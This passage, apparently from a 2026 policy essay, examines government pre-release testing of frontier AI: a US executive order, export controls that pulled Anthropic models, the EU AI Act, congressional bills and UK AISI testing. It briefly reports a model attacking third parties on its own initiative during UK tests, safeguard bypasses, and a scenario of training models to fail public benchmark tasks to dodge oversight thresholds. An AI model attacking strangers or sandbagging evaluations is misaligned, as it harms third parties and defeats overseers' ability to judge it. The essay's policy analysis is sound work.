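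5. **Disclaimer.** Nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have it before the public does, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than a month before a general launch. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, so CAISI is less central to this process than to the voluntary agreements.

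The disclaimer is also narrow. It prevents officials from citing this part of the order as authority for a licensing system, but it doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law. A later section preserves all existing agency powers. Another says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced couldn't sue for a breach of the disclaimer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president couldn't lawfully have created a permit system through this order anyway, because it cites no statute that would support one.

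The order doesn't tell officials what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", but gives officials no new power to delay a release or require a fix. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether the government might use the review period to impose informal requirements or win concessions. A developer that wants a quick launch would have reason to give in, even if officials never mentioned a penalty.

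### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. Anthropic received a letter from Secretary Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

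Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreigner.

The law firm Mayer Brown analyzed the letter's legal basis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that could end up with foreign military intelligence services. Both uses were new in several respects:

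- The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software.
- The military intelligence rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied everywhere.

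Congress was already considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. But when the government lifts a restriction within weeks, a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on, and the department can keep its reading of the law without a judge's approval.

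The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, wrote that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities, including writing code to exploit unknown software flaws. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much less serious problem. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

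On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the intervening two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

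Accounts differ on what Anthropic did to get the controls lifted. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the decision to additional safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

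### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

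OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to about 20 companies. It called the arrangement voluntary, and Altman told employees it was the best way to reach a wide release quickly. In public he called it "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026).

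The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited one. It had cited no law that would have stopped OpenAI from launching sooner. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department remove a competitor's best models from the market in one evening.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In a formal licensing system, the law forbids an activity until someone gets a license, sets conditions for getting one and punishes people who go ahead without it. Critics argue that the administration created most of these elements without a law.

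*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, made an early version of the argument. When Trump signed the order, its author had predicted that the voluntary program would become an involuntary approval system, and considered the prediction confirmed by June 26. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Lee (2026) thought the OpenAI request showed that the government was not singling out Anthropic, because a government that only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to hold back OpenAI's model as well.

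*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. It also warns that secret rules invite abuse. An administration could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other's, or delay a model that competed with a company in which the president had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but no published rule would prevent them.

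A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same story cited two people who said officials had begun deciding which organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

A good defense of the government's actions starts with timing. Models had suddenly become much better at hacking, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the order's review process wasn't due until August 1. Officials used an existing export law in one case and a request in the other. Both companies' models were on general release within about three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

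The critics are right that the government holds the power, because when a company waits for a "green light" before a launch, the government is approving that launch, whatever either side calls it. But neither company openly refused, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. The arrangement also lacks much of what makes formal licensing tolerable for companies, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and an appeal. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "almost vibes-based system" and blamed the government's failure to hire the necessary experts in advance. His criticism supports part of the testing argument, since officials who lack the skill to judge a model still have to decide what to do when someone raises an alarm.

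### What the framework leaves out

Officials finished the framework by August 3 and discussed it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent assessments.)

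Under the order, a model counts as a covered frontier model only because of its cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test it before release.

The framework also excludes open-weight models, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's August article *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), whose headline calls the distinction strange. The order contains no such exception. There are practical reasons for an exception, since many leading open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to give the NSA early access, and a rule that delayed only American open models could help their Chinese competitors.

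Officials can still test an open model after its release, but nobody can recall it, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. Review before release is therefore most valuable for open models, which the framework leaves out. A closed model might go through the full review, and at the pace UK AISI measured, an open model with similar hacking abilities could follow within a year without any review.

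The government has continued to make demands outside the framework. In early December, a White House task force on advanced AI gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The European Union's powers come from a statute, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate others.

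The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, so by December it had held the power for four months. It acts through its AI Office, and the act lets it go further at each stage:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and test results.
2. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel.
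3. For an evaluation, it can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. When it requests access, the Commission must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, which were largely missing from Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

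The act exempts some open models from its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Unlike the American framework, it therefore covers the most capable open models. But it doesn't require the Commission's approval before a launch, so officials might not begin evaluating a model until Europeans are already using it, although developers must do their own testing earlier.

The Commission also lacks some of the knowledge that makes American testing valuable. It has no nuclear weapons laboratories or signals-intelligence agency, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states. European evaluators may therefore be able to demand a model without knowing which of its answers are dangerous, and the American evaluators who do know may be unable to demand it.

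### Three bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to give the US government a similar power. Hashim and colleagues compared them in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

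| Proposal | Who would test | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |

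FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to private organizations. Their sponsors seem to believe that a government can regulate frontier models using tests that others run, as the FDA does with drugs. Under an earlier version of FRONTIER, which the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarized in July, the government would have licensed and overseen the private verifiers. Officials would need enough expertise to recognize a bad verifier, but not to repeat every test.

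The July version also set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion. A single violation at the American rate would take more than four years to reach that amount. A large developer might treat the smaller penalty as a cost of doing business, so a power to block the release would matter more than the fine.

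SAFE would give government testers the most access. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would examine models before companies used them internally as well as before public release, so testing would include models that are never released. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as the attacks in UK AISI's July tests.

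The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic introduced three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, so those measures could start several model generations late. The government could also halt a model before the testing system meant to justify that decision was ready.

SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to start again in the next Congress.

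Companies are trying to shape these laws too. In its June statement, Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. A draft bill it had circulated to legislators leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

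### Testing and the decisions of June 2026

The June episode is a check on the claim that governments regulate better when they test models themselves. The US government had early access to Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that in the weeks before launch, American officials, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. If the claim is right, those results should have influenced what the US government did next.

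The public evidence suggests that officials acted on a warning that began with a private company, rather than on their own test results. They may have confirmed the warning with their own tests, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. The NSA and the national laboratories therefore had no formal part in the decision. CAISI might have had one, since it belongs to the same department.

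Officials could reasonably take the warning seriously even though their own testers had missed the problem. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours doesn't rule out narrower ones, and Anthropic had said at launch that some would exist. Outside researchers often find what official testers overlook. A government with skilled testers should be able to check such a tip quickly by trying the bypass on Fable 5 and then giving the same code to other public models. Anthropic says the second step would have shown that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CAISI could have checked the claim.

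Withdrawing a model prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do with something else. Suppose that the chance of a cyberattack causing $10 billion in damage was 2 percent while Fable 5 was available. If attackers could switch to similar models and the withdrawal lowered the chance only to 1.9 percent, it would prevent an expected $10 million in damage. If Fable 5 had abilities that no other public model could match, and the chance fell to 0.5 percent, the withdrawal would prevent an expected $150 million. These figures are invented, but they show why officials needed to compare Fable 5 with other models to judge whether the restriction was worthwhile.

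The ban was highly disruptive. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and the ban applied to allies and Anthropic's own engineers as well as potential enemies. Officials could have asked the company to block the particular bypass, or given it a few days to start checking users' identities. Their exemptions two weeks later show that a narrower restriction was possible for Mythos 5. But officials may have had classified evidence, and they had to decide before they knew how serious the bypass was. Under those conditions, a short emergency halt is easier to justify than one lasting 19 days. Based on what the public knows, the initial alarm was reasonable, but the ban looks too broad and too long.

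The GPT-5.6 release was closer to what advocates of testing want. Officials asked for time to evaluate the model, trusted companies could use it in the meantime, and a wide release followed in less than two weeks. But the government hasn't published what it tested or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, so it's unclear whether the delay gave officials useful information or only postponed the launch.

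Less than four weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, UK AISI's tests began to produce far better evidence against Mythos 5 than the US government had made public in June. The evidence concerned what the model did on its own initiative, not what people could trick it into doing. The institute still depended on Anthropic to act on it. Under the EU's law, evidence of that quality could support an order to restrict a model if the Commission could show that the danger extended to Europe.

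## Who sees the results and who checks the testers

The UK and US governments have both tested Anthropic's models, but outsiders can judge only the British work. UK AISI published an account of what Mythos 5 had done in its July tests a week after discovering it, and included its own mistakes. The US government has not published the evidence for the restrictions it placed on the same model in June.

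When people say that access leads to better evaluation, they may mean any of these:

- Officials know more about what models can do.
- Developers fix more problems.
- The public and lawmakers can judge more for themselves, including whether the testers are any good.

Secret testing can inform officials and lead to repairs. When CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, it only had to tell OpenAI, and publishing the flaw before the repair would have put users at risk. But if nobody outside ever learns the results, legislators can't tell whether they need to change the law, or whether the testers treat companies equally. The cases so far differ widely:

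| Testing | What officials learned | What the developer fixed | What outsiders can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's red-teaming of Claude, from 2024 | Secret | Anthropic gained a classifier | Anthropic's figures for the classifier |
| CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws | Both flaws | The flaws and the repair, described later |
| US review of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Almost nothing |
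| UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5, July 2026 | The model attacked strangers | Unclear | A detailed public account |

Publication also helps officials, because testers make errors. UK AISI publicly admitted that a setup error gave OpenAI's models extra access to the Zero Energy network. An agency that made the same error in a secret test might rely on the result for years.

Good results can also have little effect outside the agency that produced them. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's new model days before it went offline in June, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Those evaluations seem to have had little influence on what happened next. Senior White House and Treasury officials argued over the decision, and no law required them to listen to CAISI.

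### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmark for cyber capability and the threshold that makes a model "covered". It doesn't classify the framework, which should explain how developers and the government deal with each other, including how officials protect a company's secrets. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that the framework was finished but the White House wouldn't describe its contents. An official said that just because things were unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

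The next day, officials briefed a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of the terms, citing people familiar with them. Officials from several offices would carry out each review. They wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible and would keep them in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The framework covered "state-of-the-art" models that posed a "national-security risk", but a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either phrase. If so, even the companies at the briefing couldn't be sure which models they should submit.

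The preference for launch-ready models makes the test more realistic, since officials test nearly the same model that the public will use. It also leaves less time to retrain the model if they find a serious problem.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group acted because, in its view, the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, and had a record of favoring some companies and punishing others. The government first responded with 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything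 of interest was blacked out.

On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the other records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described the list:

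| Withheld records | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential advice within government |
| A draft of the executive order, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

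The national-security exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework later or it repeats part of the secret threshold. A judge could decide whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds.

The framework itself takes up only 7 of the 60 pages, and most of the rest identify companies with early access to powerful models. Officials have a fair reason to keep those names from hackers, but they could withhold the names and still publish the rules. The list also shows that the messages began on June 25, more than a month before the framework's date, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules.

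The demand for publication comes from groups with different politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organized a letter to Trump from 28 groups, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian-leaning Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. Congress was trying to write laws on frontier AI without knowing what the administration already required. The groups also feared that a document shared only with the largest companies would help those companies shape the rules in their own favor.

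### What CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the details. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

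Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He welcomed the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and testing organizations. His main example was that CAISI's work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

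CAISI kept publishing assessments of Chinese models. NIST's list of the center's publications includes later assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and several documents on testing methods, but no evaluation of a named American model after June.

CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and reported the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network. "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed 28.5, but the text doesn't name them or give their separate scores. UK AISI had named Claude Mythos Preview when it published that model's result on the same network in April.

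One innocent explanation for the pattern is that anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model, while American developers lend CAISI unreleased models under agreements that protect their secrets. The pause may also have changed less than it seems, because CAISI published only a few of its evaluations even before June, and its best-known reports from the previous year were about DeepSeek.

Publishing results for only one country's models can mislead people even when every result is accurate. Suppose CAISI found serious flaws in 3 of 10 Chinese models and 3 of 10 American ones. If it published only the Chinese results, readers would see three seriously flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones.

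### What secrecy protects

The best argument for secrecy applies to the test questions. Publishing hacking tasks with working solutions would give attackers instructions and let developers train their models on the answers.

If a test decides whether a model is covered, a developer might want a *low* score. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and a model can solve 60. If half the tasks became public, the developer could train the model to fail those. It would still solve about 30 of the 50 secret tasks, so its score would fall to about 30 and it would not be covered, though it could hack as well as before.

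In this example, testers could expose the trick by comparing the two halves, because the score would be 0 out of 50 on the public tasks and 30 out of 50 on the secret ones. A government can therefore publish some of its tasks so that outsiders can judge their quality, and keep the rest secret so that developers can't train on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST service that grades models on exclusive data, although the service wasn't designed for the secret cyber threshold.

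Officials can also publish their methods. On November 24, the renamed CAISSI asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much more people can do with a model than without one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gave the public until February 22, 2027 to respond. A month earlier, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark of chemistry risks called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) said the benchmark would help government agencies judge how risky a model is. The center evidently thinks some work on chemical risks can be public. But published methods don't show how any particular model performed or whether the testers followed their own advice.

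Some test results are safe to publish only after a delay. A flaw that a developer can fix should stay secret until it is fixed, as is common practice in software security. A model's general level of ability is safer to disclose. For example, UK AISI published how often GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, how long it took and what it cost. A hospital could decide to improve its defenses after seeing those figures, and they don't explain how to break in. Criminals can also use them to judge which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking, but developers advertise their models' abilities anyway.

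For sensitive cases, a redacted summary could include the number of models tested, the days spent on each, how serious any problems were and whether the developer fixed them. It could also include how many models the government had reviewed and how long each review delayed a launch.

Secrecy is hardest to defend for procedures, because a hacker gains little from knowing which office reviews a model or how a company can appeal. The order requires officials to protect the companies' secrets, and defenders could also argue that private terms made companies more willing to join a voluntary scheme. Those reasons would justify removing details about individual companies from the framework, but not withholding all seven pages.

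### The NSA's double role

The NSA helps write the secret benchmark and then decides which models pass. The Federation of American Scientists criticized this arrangement in October 2026 because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had made a similar complaint on the day Trump signed the order. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they can't see or contest the test that labels it.

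Even an honest and competent agency can get a borderline case wrong. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI uses, has 41 tasks. If a model solved 20 of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 64 percent. If the threshold were 50 percent, chance could decide whether the model was covered. An outside reviewer would ask for more tasks or repeated runs. The NSA may already use both, but people without access to its benchmark can't check.

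The agency also has a stake in where the threshold is set, because it wants powerful models for its own operations and a low threshold would bring more of them to the government early. There is no public evidence that it has set the threshold low for that reason. Its consultations with CISA and White House advisers may restrain it, but they belong to the same executive branch as the agency.

The case for the NSA is that few organizations know as much about breaking into computers. It also knows what foreign hackers are attempting, and much of that knowledge has to stay secret. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, would still put oversight "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned." A civilian regulator could take technical advice from the NSA without giving it the final decision.

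The Federation of American Scientists would leave the decision with the agencies but add an outside assessor. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers to this role. These are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government. The four it names are a MITRE center for national security engineering, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have experience in AI and cybersecurity, secure buildings and staff who already work with the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

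The proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. Cleared agencies would still give final authorization. NIST would separately publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does, so that a power company or hospital could see whether it qualified.

The federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centers already have contracts and facilities. Time may be the bigger difficulty, because if an assessor needed 10 of the 30 days to check the results, the government's own testers would have only 20 unless both teams worked at once. Each extra organization with a copy of the model, or a connection to it, is also another target for thieves.

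These centers are more independent of AI companies than of the government. All four work for the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their staff could catch technical errors but might hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold was wrong. The check would be stronger if they could report disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material. They could also recheck a random sample of decisions after launch instead of delaying every model.

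### One government as tester, customer and promoter

Even without the NSA, CAISI is in an awkward position because it both examines the industry and defends it against foreign regulation. Its tasks also include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations of AI that federal offices may buy.

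Each role could distort testing. A promoter of American AI may prefer not to publicize an American model's failures. A customer may be lenient with a supplier it can't replace, or punish one that refuses its terms, as the Pentagon appears to have done with Anthropic. Congress faced a similar conflict in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

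The record on AI doesn't show simple favoritism toward industry. CAISI's silence about American models could reflect a wish to promote the industry, but security and confidentiality could also explain it. In June the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, took a leading American company's best models off the market. Politics seems to have overridden the testers' findings more than commercial loyalty distorted them.

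Transformer reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Money is a more obvious reason for the difference than conflicts of interest, though those might contribute. CAISI had about $15 million this year, including a government loan, while UK AISI had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. CAISI may also have found weaknesses that the companies didn't publish.

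Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department to separate it from Commerce's growth mission. Energy and Defense have better security expertise, but both use frontier models in their own work. Moving CAISI to either would replace some of the conflict of interest that comes from promoting the industry with one that comes from being its customer. An independent agency would avoid both conflicts, but it would have to build its own links to the people who hold nuclear and intelligence secrets.

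A reasonable opposing view is that customers make the best testers. A military unit that relies on a model could lose lives if it fails, while a company that only inspects the model loses little. The Pentagon's checks on new Claude models fit this view. An agency can also refuse to sign a contract, which gives it more power over a developer than a voluntary tester has.

This argument works well for faults that hurt the customer, such as invented facts, leaked data and unreliable software, but badly for harm to other people. An intelligence agency doesn't suffer if a model helps a stranger design a pathogen, and it may value the same hacking skill that worries a hospital. Officials who have bought a system may also be reluctant to admit they chose badly. Customers' tests are therefore useful evidence about reliability, but somebody without a stake in the purchase should judge the dangers to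 the public.

### A second opinion from Britain

A foreign government could provide some of the independence that testers within one government lack. But in September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

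A senior American official said the policy was meant to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said it covered every new frontier model and applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. The US government's wishes may therefore explain that decision better than any ill feeling over the July incident. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second refusal by Anthropic within the month.

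The American position is partly reasonable. If a new model can find vulnerabilities in the software that runs American power stations, the government may want to fix them before anyone abroad has access to the model. UK AISI had also just let models attack third parties. But the institute belongs to a close ally, and its testing is most useful before a model is released. If American officials used their full 30 days and the developer then released the model immediately, the institute would have no time to test it first.

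The policy apparently lasted only a few weeks. On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in The Straits Times, noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the companies had immediately commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

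Later events support the report. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch, though this doesn't show whether American officials had to finish first. No law protects British access, so the White House could make the same request again.

How much a second government's tests add depends on how much its methods differ from the first's. Suppose each team has a 40 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If they use the same prompts and share the same blind spots, both will miss it 40 percent of the time. The real figure is probably between the two.

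Joint testing is not the same as replication. When CAISI and UK AISI examined Kimi K3 together, they pooled expertise and could check each other's work, but they reported one set of results from the same benchmarks. Two teams that worked separately and compared results only at the end would be more likely to catch errors. Separate testing would also take more of the developer's time, so it would make sense to reserve it for the most capable models.

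Britain has its own reasons to be polite to American developers. Its government has explored using Claude in public services, and UK AISI needs the developers' consent to test American models early. But Britain has less reason than Washington to protect the reputation of American companies, and it publishes more. American voters and legislators learned from UK AISI what Mythos 5 did to strangers and how easily GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network.
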